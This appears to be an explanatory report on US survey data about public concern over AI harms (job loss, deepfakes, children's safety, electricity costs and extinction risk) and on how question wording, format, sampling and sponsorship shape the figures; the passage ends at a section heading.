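# How worried people are about AI's concrete harms and about human extinction, and how much those worries move them to act

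## Concern, salience and willingness to act: what surveys can measure

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans said they worry that AI could threaten human survival. But when Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only about 1 percent name technology.

Both numbers can be right, because the two pollsters asked different things. Quinnipiac's interviewers named the danger and asked only how much it concerned people. Gallup's respondents have to think of technology unprompted and put it ahead of every other problem. The gap also appears when the same people answer both kinds of question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6 percent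 put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. About 2 percent did both, so most of the people who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely. They presumably ranked it highly because of other worries about AI.

Those other worries are mostly about concrete harms that people can already see or expect in their own lives: losing a job to AI, harm to children, deepfakes (AI-generated images, audio or video made to pass for real), and higher electricity bills where data centers (the buildings that house AI's computers) use a lot of the grid's power. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans, though many pollsters use looser wordings such as a "threat to human survival".

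### Four things that come apart

Stated concern is the share of people who say they are worried about something when a pollster names it. Issue salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with all others, as shown by ranking it, raising it unprompted or voting on it. Policy support is agreement with a proposed rule or ban when a pollster asks. Willingness to act is readiness to do something about the issue, such as signing a petition, donating, protesting or changing a vote. Signing a petition is stronger evidence of this willingness than telling a pollster you would act.

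Ruth, an invented bookkeeper in Ohio, tells an interviewer that she is very concerned about AI threatening human survival, and she means it. She also wants AI companies to meet safety standards. If the interviewer had asked her to name the country's biggest problem before mentioning AI, she would have said grocery prices, and that is the issue she votes on in November. She says she would sign a petition about AI, but she doesn't open the email with the link. In the spring, though, she drives to a county meeting to speak against a data center because her power bill has gone up. If a pollster there asked whether she had come because of AI, she might well say no.

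Policy support is the easiest of the four to read too much into. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86 percent of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9 percent were opposed. Ruth is in the 86 percent, but a legislator can't tell from her answer whether she would notice if the bill failed.

### Issue publics

Political scientists met this problem long before AI. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, argued that most people have few firm opinions on policy. When interviewers asked the same people the same questions years apart, many of the answers changed almost as if at random. On a given issue, however, a minority did have settled views, and Converse called such a minority an issue public.

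The psychologist Jon Krosnick built on the idea in *Government policy and citizen passion* (1990), arguing that the American public looks like many small issue publics, each made up of people who care passionately about a single issue. Most Americans belong to very few of them, and which ones they join depends on their self-interest, the groups they identify with and the values they cherish. Members think about their issue often, see rival candidates as far apart on it, and vote for president partly based on it. Their opinions on the issue also resist change and so stay stable for years.

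On this account, 73 percent of a country could not be an issue public for AI extinction, and few other issues could have a public that large. An issue public of 3 or 4 percent would be quite ordinary, and could matter a good deal to a candidate in a close race. People would also be more easily drawn in by self-interest for some AI worries than for others. An illustrator who has lost commissions has a personal stake that is hard to match for a danger facing everybody equally.

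*The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation* (Krosnick, 1988) defines the importance of an attitude as a person's interest in it or concern about it. According to the paper, an attitude affects a person's vote only if it comes to mind when the person judges the candidates and the person sees a difference between the candidates on that issue. Important attitudes are more likely to meet both conditions. People think about them more, so they come to mind more readily. People also follow what candidates say about the issues they care about, and guess from party platforms or endorsements when candidates say little. The second condition is an obstacle for AI, because when both candidates promise to protect children and keep bills down, even a voter who cares deeply about AI has little basis for choosing between them on that issue.

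Researchers disputed the evidence that stated importance affects votes. In 1979 and 1980 the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of academic surveys, tried new questions on how important each issue was to respondents. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, tested these questions and found that voters gave no more weight to the issues they had called important than to the rest. If that is right, asking people how important an issue is to them does not help predict how they will vote.

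Krosnick thought the fault lay in the statistics. The right test, on this view, is an equation of the form

candidate preference = α₁V + α₂I + α₃(V × I)

where V is the voter's position on a policy and I is how important the voter says it is. The third term carries the hypothesis: if importance matters, a voter's position should predict the choice of candidate better when I is high. Niemi and Bartels, and four other studies that found nothing, appear to have used the product without the first two terms, which muddles the estimate. Studies that measured how close voters stood to each candidate had a different trouble. Some people adopt the views of a candidate they already like, or imagine that the candidate agrees with them. Both habits are probably commonest among people who care little about the issue, and both make those people look like issue voters. Krosnick reanalyzed surveys from the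 1968, 1980 and 1984 elections with a method meant to avoid these faults, and found that important attitudes did have more influence on candidate preference.

That supports the theory more than it supports the pollster's shortcut of using stated importance to predict votes. Krosnick's result is an average difference between people who rate an issue high and people who rate it low, so it doesn't predict how a particular person who calls an issue "very important to my vote" will vote. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, notes that some researchers still question how well the importance people state in a survey predicts their voting.

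### What the "most important problem" question measures

The usual alternative to asking people to rate an issue's importance is to see which issues they name themselves. George Gallup developed the most-important-problem question in the 1930s, and pollsters have used it in hundreds of surveys since. Researchers long treated the answers as a direct measure of salience. In *On the Salience of Political Issues*, Wlezien (2003 working paper, published 2005) argued that the answers mix how much an issue matters to people with how bad things are at the moment.

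The argument starts from a standard model of voting, in which people prefer politicians whose positions are close to their own. In simplified form, a person's liking for a politician is

U = a + B · Σ bⱼ |Sⱼ − Qⱼ| + u

Here Sⱼ is what the person wants on issue j, Qⱼ is where the politician stands, and bⱼ is the importance the person gives that issue, expressed as a weight; the weights sum to one. B is negative because distance reduces liking, a is a constant, and u covers everything else. Wlezien then lets Q stand for the policy or conditions people get. The distance |Sⱼ − Qⱼ| becomes the size of the problem, and importance times distance gives an "important problem". The answer to Gallup's question is the issue with the largest product.

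Suppose AI matters more to Ruth than prices do, with a weight of 0.3 against 0.2, and the remaining weight is spread thinly over other issues. On a ten-point scale, she is 2 points from what she wants on AI, where little has yet gone wrong for her, and 8 points from what she wants on prices. Multiplying weight by distance gives 0.6 for AI and 1.6 for prices, so she still tells Gallup "prices". If prices ease until she is only 2 points away, their product falls to 0.4 and she says "AI", although nothing about AI or her view of it has changed. Wlezien made the general point when he wrote, "Give us peace and we need to look elsewhere".

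Gallup answers from 1973 to 2000 fit this pattern. Wlezien compared them with an index of leading economic indicators and, as a rough measure of perceived foreign threat, how much more Americans disliked Russia than liked it. When the economy weakened, more people named the economy, and mentions of other problems fell by nearly the same amount. The two measures accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in economic answers, just under 60 percent for foreign affairs, and about 68 percent for all remaining problems, the category that would include AI. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were fewer than thirty yearly observations and the measure of threat was so rough. The direction of the effect is more reliable, and it implies that a good part of the movement in AI's share of answers may come from petrol prices and wars.

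New issues faced strong competition for voters' attention in late 2026. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities, and *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (YouGov, 2026) reported that the importance of inflation had never been higher in YouGov's polling. AI could therefore have become more important to people in those months without being mentioned more often in surveys.

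Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that asking for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" produced very similar answers, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Respondents also interpret the question differently. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, distinguished a personal reading (the issue that matters most to me) from a contextual one (the issue at the top of the national agenda). In the 2005 British election, respondents without much knowledge often named whatever was prominent in the campaign. A rise in mentions of AI after a month of headlines could therefore reflect the news coverage rather than greater personal concern.

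The question is also poorly suited to measuring concern about extinction risk because it asks about this country today. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) examined how this wording affected mentions of climate change in 2009. It used split-sample experiments, in which random groups of people get different wordings, so that a difference in the answers comes from the wording. In the first experiment, 1 percent of people named global warming or the environment when asked the traditional question, 7 percent when asked about the world today, and 14 percent when asked about the world in the future. When people were asked to name the most serious problem facing the world in the future "if nothing is done to ...", 25 percent did, more than gave any other answer. Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49 percent to 10.

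A third experiment tested twelve versions of the question to separate the effects of each change. Asking about the world instead of the country added about 10 points to the environment's share, asking about the future instead of today added about 6, and including the clause about nothing being done added about 2. Replacing "important" with "serious" made no difference. AI extinction resembles climate change in all three respects that mattered, since it would be worldwide, it lies in the future, and many people may expect somebody to prevent it. So a figure of 1 percent on the traditional question is weak evidence that people think the danger trivial. It is still fair evidence that the danger does not compete with today's problems for their attention, which gives a politician facing an election next month reason to care more about the old wording than the new one. Yeager and colleagues did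 not regard the traditional question as flawed.

### Question formats and which way they push

Between the worry scale and the open question lie several other formats. None is neutral.

| Format | What people do | Effect on AI's number |
|---|---|---|
| Single-item worry scale | Say how worried they are about one named thing | Pushes it up: nothing competes, and "somewhat" usually counts as worried |
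| Tick-all list | Mark every item that worries them | Pushes it up, though less than separate ratings do, since people skim lists |
| Pick-three (or two, or one) | Choose a fixed number of issues from a list | Pushes it down for an issue that many people care about moderately |
| Open question | Name a problem in their own words | Pushes it far down for anything new, distant or rarely in the news |
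| Max-diff ranking | Choose the most important issue from a small set, many times over with different sets | No fixed direction: AI gets a rank even from people who would never raise it |
| "Factor in your vote" | Say whether, or how much, an issue will affect their vote | Pushes it up: the answer costs nothing, and people judge their own reasons poorly |

The federal deficit shows how much it can matter whether a survey asks people to rate problems or to pick the most important ones. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey in which people rated national problems by size, and its headline listed the deficit alongside inflation. *Poll* (Rowland, 2026) described an October poll in which registered voters chose their top three issues. Inflation was among them for 46 percent, while the national debt and government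 spending was near the bottom at 13 percent. The two polls differ in date, population and wording, so question format cannot explain the whole gap. But many people evidently believe the deficit is a very big problem and would still deal with three others first. Much of the public may see AI the same way.

Rating questions produce high figures because a person's answer to one doesn't limit their answer to the next. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans separately how excited and how concerned they were about AI, and found that 35 percent were very or somewhat excited and 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned. These add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent of the sample was both. Combining "very" and "somewhat" also hides how strongly people feel, since a little under half of the 80 percent chose "very".

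Results from a pick-three list also depend on which issues the pollster includes and how they are divided. An issue missing from the list scores close to zero however much people care about it. A single "AI" item will score higher than "AI and jobs" or "AI and children" would if both were listed, because those two items split the same people. Max-diff reduces some of these problems by having respondents make many small choices, which makes it good at separating issues that everyone calls important. But its scores are purely relative, so AI could beat trade policy in most of the sets that include both even if nobody votes on either issue.

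Even a single pollster's results can be hard to compare over time if the question format changes. YouGov used to have people rate the importance of each issue and then choose among those they had rated equally. Since June 2025 it has shown the whole list at once. Some of any shift in AI's share across that month is probably due to this change.

Merely naming a harm raises reported worry, and the political scientist John Zaller's influential model of how people answer surveys, the Receive-Accept-Sample model, helps explain why. In this model, people take in messages from politicians and the media, accept some of them, and answer questions from a sample of whatever is at the front of their minds. Few people have a settled opinion on AI and human survival. When an interviewer names the danger, respondents think of it and of related films and news stories, whereas an open question leaves them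 to recall it themselves. The wording also implies that sensible people take the matter seriously, and it is awkward to tell a stranger that you are "not concerned at all" about human extinction.

Ruth's concern can be real even though she needed reminding of it, so such answers should not be dismissed for that reason. Zaller later wrote that the book presenting the model had overstated the importance of opinions that follow cues from elites. He said it had understated opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words for a pollster, and that it had left out Converse's issue publics. Surveys can miss real concern when they use open questions and exaggerate slight concern when they use worry scales.

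### Samples and sponsors

All of this assumes that the people answering resemble the public. In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, as when a computer dials telephone numbers at random. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for small rewards. Pollsters then weight the results, counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the census on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for traits nobody measured, and people who take online surveys for money may well be more comfortable with technology than the rest of the public. The margin of error covers only the chance variation from drawing a sample, not the effect of people refusing to take part. For a simple random sample of 1,397 adults, the size of Quinnipiac's March poll, the margin would be about 2.6 percentage points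 either way. eMarketer's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) gives 3.3, and the difference is probably due to weighting, which makes estimates less precise. In the climate experiments of Yeager and colleagues, about one in eight of the people the telephone survey tried to reach took part, and about one in fifty of those invited from the opt-in panel. Even so, the change in wording moved answers by about the same amount in the panel as in the random samples. Differences between two wordings within one poll can therefore be trusted more than the level of either answer.

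Random sampling doesn't correct for slanted questions, so it matters who pays for a poll. AI companies, party pollsters and campaign groups all commission polls on AI. A company may want to show that the public is hopeful, or that the company listens. Party pollsters look for messages that win votes, and campaign groups need a large majority to show legislators. Without falsifying anything, a sponsor can choose the topics, wording and order of the questions, and leave disappointing results unpublished. Quinnipiac's 86 percent came from a question that mentioned a drawback, slower AI development. A group campaigning for the same standards could omit the drawback, and a company opposed to them could substitute a worse one, such as falling behind China.

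A reputable polling firm is a reason to trust a survey's sample, but not necessarily its questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, hired the independent firm SSRS to survey 1,330 US citizens about AI and data centers, but campaign groups can hire reputable firms too. To judge the questions, a reader needs the full questionnaire, in the order people heard it.

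## Surveys that ask about many AI harms at once

If one poll finds 71 percent worried about AI and jobs, and another finds 27 percent worried about rogue AI, the gap may come from differences in the questions. For a fair comparison, the same people must judge both harms in the same survey, ideally on the same scale. A few surveys from 2025 and 2026 come close to this, but their results differ more than one might expect on which harms worry people most.

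### Job loss first, rogue AI last

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, commissioned the largest of these surveys, the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic 2026). YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between November 1 and December 11, 2025, with a separate sample for each state. Job loss was the most common worry, at 64 percent. It came first in every state, ranging from 57 percent in Mississippi to 71 percent in Iowa. Cognitive dependency (relying on AI until one can no longer think for oneself) worried 56 percent, and misinformation 52 percent. Fewer people cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism, and fewer still cited AI "going rogue". The news site The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* gives the figure for rogue AI as 27 percent, the lowest of all.

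Only the top three harms worried a majority, so criminal use, surveillance and terrorism must each have worried between 27 and 50 percent of respondents. That puts them less than 23 points ahead of rogue AI, compared with 37 points for job loss.

People flagged which of 20 possible harms personally concerned them, then rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the bottom point as worried, including those who chose the second point, "somewhat worried". If Ruth, the bookkeeper, flags job loss and picks "somewhat worried", she adds as much to the 64 percent as a laid-off copywriter who picks the top of the scale. If she skims past the line about rogue AI, she presumably counts as not worried about it, though she told an interviewer who named the danger that it concerned her very much.

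The flagging step probably lowers the figures most for dangers that people seldom think about. That may partly explain why the figure for rogue AI was so far below the 73 percent that Quinnipiac University found for human survival, although the two polls were also taken about ten months apart and worded the danger differently.

Anthropic used yet another format to ask about hopes, letting people choose only three from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first with 48 percent, but Anthropic warns against comparing that figure with the 64 percent for job loss.

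Because the sample is so large, the sampling error in the national figures is only about 0.6 points. The bigger uncertainty is who joins an online panel. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 percent were worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who did not use AI at all. If heavy users make up a larger share of YouGov's panel than of the country, the true share of people worried about job loss is probably above 64 percent.

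Anthropic's interest in the results is another reason to treat them with caution. It did publish some findings unfavorable to AI companies, including that only 15 percent of Americans trusted them to make decisions about how the technology develops, the lowest figure for any institution listed. But Anthropic also chose the 20 harms, and it ends its report by pointing readers to its own policy proposals. How people ranked the harms is more trustworthy than the choice of harms.

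### A narrower gap in other surveys

In August 2025 Ipsos (2025), which polls for the news agency Reuters, asked 4,446 adults from a randomly recruited panel how concerned they were about each of four effects of AI. Of these adults, 77 percent were concerned about rivals using AI to cause political chaos, 71 percent about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, 66 percent about people replacing in-person relationships with AI companions, and 61 percent about the amount of electricity AI needs. However, more people were "very concerned" about AI companions (33 percent) than about job loss (30 percent).

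Of the same people, 78 percent were also concerned that Social Security would not be there when needed, 73 percent were concerned about a recession, and 60 percent were concerned about unauthorized immigration. About as many were concerned about losing jobs to AI as about a recession.

Ipsos also asked whether people agreed that AI's uncontrollable effects "may risk the future of humankind". 58 percent agreed, compared with 71 percent who were concerned about jobs. But a fifth of people answered "don't know", which wasn't an option on the jobs question. Among those who took a side, 74 percent agreed with the statement about humankind and 72 percent were concerned about jobs.

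That calculation favors extinction risk because it assumes that the undecided would have split like everyone else. People also tend to agree with statements in polls, and accepting that AI "may" be a danger is easier than worrying about it. In the same survey, only 47 percent agreed that AI is bad for humanity. Even so, the gap here depends on how one counts "don't know" answers, which makes it very different from Anthropic's 37-point gap.

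Ipsos (2026) polled 4,531 adults in June 2026 and found that 75 percent were concerned that AI would eliminate jobs in some professions. The 71 percent in the earlier survey were concerned about a more severe prospect, too many people permanently out of work, so the rise is not evidence of a trend. In the Reuters article *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work*, Lange and Rozen (2026) compared one question with an earlier poll and reported that worry about the increased use of AI had risen from 68 percent in 2023 to 73 percent.

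A much smaller study suggests a gap of similar size. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an experiment that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025 with 403 people in the United States. Participants rated 16 concerns, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, including deepfakes, had the highest average rating, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian governments using AI for control, then job loss. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every field and might use that power in ways that harm humanity, came thirteenth. The possibility that AI systems suffer came last.

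The concern ranked thirteenth out of 16 scored only slightly below many of those above it. *What's scaring people about AI?*, the shorter version of the study by Travis M., reports that the concerns between the top three and AI suffering had similar scores, including job loss and superintelligence. Every concern except AI suffering averaged more than 2, the score for "somewhat concerned". With so few participants, many of the middle ranks could change if somebody repeated the study.

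The size of the gap may depend on whether a survey makes people judge every harm. Clearer Thinking required participants to rate superintelligence, and they rated it only a little below most other concerns. Anthropic's participants did not have to address rogue AI, and most of them didn't. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether this explains the gap.

### Harms that outrank job loss

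Job loss led Anthropic's list but came third in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June and July 2026, the center asked 1,320 adults whether AI's effect on various areas of life would be positive or negative over the next ten years. Sixty-nine percent expected a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, 61 percent on children's safety online, 58 percent on employment, 51 percent on the accuracy of news and information online, 48 percent on the environment and 40 percent on education. The three-point gap between children's safety and employment is too small to rank them with confidence, but more people expected a very negative effect on children's safety (40 percent) than on employment (32 percent).

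These answers are forecasts, and people can expect a harm without worrying much about it, as a retired person might with job losses. The format may also make privacy rank higher among the harms, because only 6 percent expected AI to improve it, compared with 12 percent for jobs and 29 percent for education.

Chapman University regularly surveys Americans about dozens of fears, including some about AI. The radio program Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported the rankings from the latest survey, which began in the spring. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as usual. AI harming the political process was third, just behind another world war, and AI hurting the economy was seventh. AI hurting the environment came right after high medical bills, which were eighteenth. AI replacing people at work was lower still, but it and AI harming personal relationships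 were both in the top 25.

Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*, drew a more dramatic conclusion from the same ranking, because fear of AI ranked above fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill. Chapman ranked fears by the share of people who are afraid or very afraid, which shows how widespread each fear is, not that anyone would accept a relative's cancer to be rid of AI.

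The table puts these results side by side. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Harm | Anthropic, late 2025: % worried | Ipsos, August 2025: % concerned | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026: % expecting a negative effect | Chapman 2026, from Marketplace: rank among all fears | Clearer Thinking 2025, from Travis M.: rank among 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 64 | 71 | 58 | Top 25 | 4th |
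| Misinformation, deepfakes | 52 | – | 51 (accuracy of news) | – | 1st |
| Harm to politics | – | 77 (chaos caused by rivals) | – | 3rd | – |
| Crime and scams | Under 50 | – | – | – | 2nd |
| Surveillance, loss of privacy | Under 50 | – | 69 | – | 3rd (authoritarian control) |
| Harm to children | – | – | 61 (safety online) | – | Left out |
| Electricity and environment | – | 61 (electricity use) | 38 (household utility costs) | About 19th (environment) | Left out |
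| Cognitive dependency | 56 | – | – | – | – |
| Relationships with AI | – | 66 | – | Top 25 | 15th |
| AI beyond human control | 27 ("going rogue") | 58 (agreed with a statement) | Left out | – | 13th (superintelligence) |

The figures within a column are comparable because the same people, or at least people in the same survey program, answered similar questions. Two figures need extra care. The 58 percent from Ipsos comes from an agree-or-disagree question, and Annenberg's 38 percent for utility costs comes from its February and March wave, when 26 percent of people were unsure.

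The figures in each row aren't directly comparable because the surveys measured different things. On jobs, Ipsos found in August 2025 that 71 percent of people were at least somewhat concerned about permanent mass unemployment. That winter, 64 percent of people in Anthropic's survey flagged job loss on a long list, and the next summer Annenberg found that 58 percent expected AI to be bad for employment. These figures therefore don't show that worry about jobs fell. The electricity figures are even less comparable, since someone can dislike how much power AI uses without expecting a higher bill.

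### Are the leading worries really concrete?

Anthropic describes the most common worries in its survey as near-term and concrete, and says each has a precedent in an older technology, as when automation took people's jobs and social media spread misinformation. "Concrete" doesn't fit cognitive dependency, the second most common worry, very well. Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who weren't. So roughly 11 percent of Americans are worried about dependency and expect significant disruption, while 15 percent expect it but aren't worried. Most people with this worry must be thinking of the future or of other people.

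People often worry less about AI harming them or their household than about it harming society. In the June 2026 Ipsos survey, 75 percent were concerned about AI eliminating jobs in some professions, but 53 percent were concerned about it putting them or someone in their household out of work. Clearer Thinking found that 55 percent of its participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35 percent about its effects on their own lives. Travis M. compared each person's two answers and found that 43 percent were more worried for society than for themselves, while only 2.4 percent were more worried for themselves. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) found a similar gap, with 49.2 percent afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce and 44.6 percent afraid of being unemployed.

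Some harms that already exist also rank low. Clearer Thinking's participants ranked low-quality AI content and relationships with AI below superintelligence, although low-quality AI content is already easy to find. Electricity use came last of the four AI worries that Ipsos asked about in 2025.

Whether a harm is concrete explains only part of how people rank AI harms. Who does the harm also seems to matter. Political chaos, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control all involve people using AI against other people, and they rank high wherever pollsters ask about them. Job loss arguably belongs with them, since an employer has to decide to replace somebody. Quinnipiac University found the same pattern in September 2026. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist there, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans.

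Even this has exceptions. "Ceding more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh on Clearer Thinking's list, above plagiarism and discrimination, and it describes a loss of human control with no malicious actor. In the August 2025 Ipsos survey, 67 percent agreed that AI will have unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately be unable to control. Respondents may find a gradual loss of control easier to imagine than an AI that turns on its makers, or the phrase "going rogue" may remind them of bad films.

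In Anthropic's survey, people worry much more about job loss than about AI escaping control. The gap is much smaller in Clearer Thinking's survey, and in the Ipsos survey, which worry ranks higher depends on how one treats undecided respondents. These surveys don't support the broader claim that every concrete harm worries people more than extinction does.

### Worries missing from the lists

Travis M. lists four concerns that the Clearer Thinking study missed because they became more prominent while it was under way: children's access to inappropriate content, the effects of data centers on nearby communities, the energy and water those centers use, and the chance that a bubble in AI companies' share prices bursts and damages the economy. Children's safety and electricity costs have since become two of the main subjects of public argument about AI, but the study can't be used to rank either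 against the concerns it covered.

Other surveys leave out different harms. Ipsos asked in August 2025 about the electricity AI uses but not about household bills, and the four worries it listed did not include children's safety or deepfakes. Annenberg asked about children's safety and utility costs but not about extinction or loss of control. So none of these three surveys shows how worries about job loss, harm to children, deepfakes, electricity bills and extinction rank against one another.

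Adding items to a list can also make worry appear to rise. Marketplace reported that fears about AI had entered Chapman's top ten for the first time in 2026. Chapman's alphabetical list for 2025 has only one entry under "Artificial Intelligence", about replacing people in the workforce. If the items on politics and the economy were new in 2026, AI may have reached the top ten partly because Chapman asked about more AI harms. The survey may also understate current worry. Marketplace pointed out that Chapman interviewed people in the spring, before local opposition to data centers had really hardened.

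### One general unease

In the Clearer Thinking data, people who were more concerned about any one of the 16 harms tended to be more concerned about all the others. The average correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This suggests that the public does not divide into people afraid for their jobs and people afraid for the species, as a ranking of harms can imply. Travis M. also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits behind many answers, and found that one factor accounted for about 50 percent of the variation.

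The report presents these as two separate pieces of evidence, but they are nearly the same one. When n answers all correlate with one another at about r, the largest factor accounts for a share of roughly

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

and with n = 16 and r = 0.48 this comes to 51 percent. Some of the correlation may also come from habits of answering, since some people choose high numbers on any scale. Still, somebody who is very worried about deepfakes is probably more worried than average about superintelligence as well.

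Clearer Thinking tested whether describing harms in more detail would raise concern. Half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each harm, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The long description of superintelligence included the phrase "the end of all life on earth". Average concern across all 16 harms was 0.14 points higher with the long descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Travis M. takes this as a sign that describing risks in detail does not skew such studies. But with only about 200 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

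Democrats and Republicans differ less in their worries about AI than they do on most American issues. In Anthropic's survey, 67 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans were worried about job loss. In Ipsos's August 2025 survey, the parties were 8 points apart on AI and jobs, compared with 46 points on unauthorized immigration. Republicans were as concerned about AI companions as Democrats were.

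That agreement may be weakening, at least among the most worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported in September that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Anthropic had already noticed that people differed mostly in how strongly they felt. The share of Democrats who told Ipsos they were very concerned about jobs was 9 points higher than the share of Republicans in August 2025 and 19 points higher in June 2026. The wording changed between those two surveys, so it is hard to say how much the parties had moved apart.

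### Beyond the United States

Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* includes a question about AI's overall effect on society today. Most Americans called the effect mixed, 35 percent called it negative, and 10 percent called it positive. The answers don't show which harms shaped these views.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* covers particular worries in many more countries, but its respondents were all Claude users, a very unusual group. Over one week in December, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people took part, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. Job loss and cognitive dependency were among their main fears, as they were among the American public.

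The participants were volunteers who already used one company's product, so the project can't show how many people in any country are worried. In the American survey, people who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list. People in the interviews described their fears in conversation instead of ticking them off a list as in the surveys, which makes it less likely that job loss and dependency came out on top only because of how Anthropic had written its list. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times more likely than the average participant to say they had witnessed people's thinking decline, presumably in their students.

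### Which harms people want the government to handle

The harms that worry people most are not always the ones they most want the government to address. Anthropic found that 71 percent of Americans thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. When it then asked how heavily the government should be involved in each of eight areas, majorities wanted more than a minimal role only in privacy (56 percent) and child safety (52 percent). Liability for harm came close, at 49 percent.

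Fewer than half of the same people had been worried about surveillance, the listed harm closest to privacy, so some evidently wanted the government to protect privacy without worrying about surveillance themselves. People can want a rule against something they don't expect to suffer. It may also be easier to picture a law that protects personal data or children than one that stops people from losing the ability to think.

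Anthropic also asked what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, and let people choose only three answers. Making AI companies legally liable for harm was the most popular, at 47 percent, followed by putting safety before growth, at 44 percent. Another 29 percent chose independent watchdogs with real power, and 27 percent chose slowing AI development for safety.

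## Surveys on job loss, children's safety and deepfakes

Americans are much more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs in general than to worry about losing their own. In March 2026, 70 percent told Quinnipiac University that AI would probably reduce the number of job opportunities, while 30 percent of people with jobs were concerned that it might make their jobs obsolete. Both figures have risen since April 2025, when they were 56 and 21 percent, and the gap between them has not narrowed.

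Among workers, 71 percent of those in white-collar jobs and 73 percent of those in blue-collar jobs also expected fewer jobs, so the gap can't be explained by the fact that Quinnipiac asked only workers about their own jobs. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, thought people were more willing to predict a tougher market "than to picture themselves on the losing end". Some of this may be wishful thinking, but a person can consistently give both answers. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who had forecast fewer jobs would be right even though nine in ten workers would keep theirs.

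### Workers and their own jobs

Gallup has been asking workers about their own jobs for longer. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27 percent of workers worried about their jobs becoming obsolete, up seven points from a year before. The question, as worded in Gallup (2023), is about "technology" in general and what might happen "to you, personally, in the near future". Some of the 27 percent may have been thinking of warehouse robots or self-checkout tills.

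Gallup (2026) also had a small sample, 507 workers, and a margin of error of up to 6 points. The margin is wider for a change between two polls, roughly 7 points here if the 2025 sample was about the same size, so Gallup's one-year rise could just barely be due to chance. Quinnipiac's nine-point rise, from a sample of 800 workers in 2026, makes that less likely.

The longer trend is clearer. The share of workers who fear technology will make their jobs obsolete has more than doubled from 13 percent in 2017, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a report on the Gallup survey by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Fear of benefit cuts is still more common, at a third of workers, while 24 percent feared a layoff.

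Fewer people expect to lose their jobs than worry about it. LatestLY (2026) summarized a separate Gallup poll from February 2026, in which about 18 percent of workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their role within five years, up from 15 percent in 2025. Sanders (2026) reported from the same polling that more employees were using AI frequently. Workers as a group have evidently not become less worried as they use AI more, though using it may affect individuals differently.

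Which groups worry more about job loss depends on the question. In Quinnipiac's poll, 78 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans expected fewer jobs, but employed Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about their own jobs, at 24 and 26 percent. The groups are small, but the contrast suggests that forecasts about the whole economy partly reflect what people think of AI companies, or of the government that is supposed to restrain them. Sex mattered more for the personal question, with 39 percent of working women concerned and 23 percent of working men. White-collar workers were more concerned than blue-collar workers, 32 percent against 22, although 9 percent of each group were very concerned.

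Surveys differ on how worried low-paid workers are. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports on an online survey of 3,048 such workers by the pollster HarrisX and Merit America, a nonprofit that trains people for better-paid work. In Quinnipiac's poll, however, only 30 percent of workers in households with incomes under $50,000 were concerned about their jobs becoming obsolete, the same as workers overall. Workers can feel that AI threatens their jobs without expecting those jobs to disappear, and an organization that offers retraining has some interest in using the broader word "threatens."

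### Young people and jobs they do not have yet

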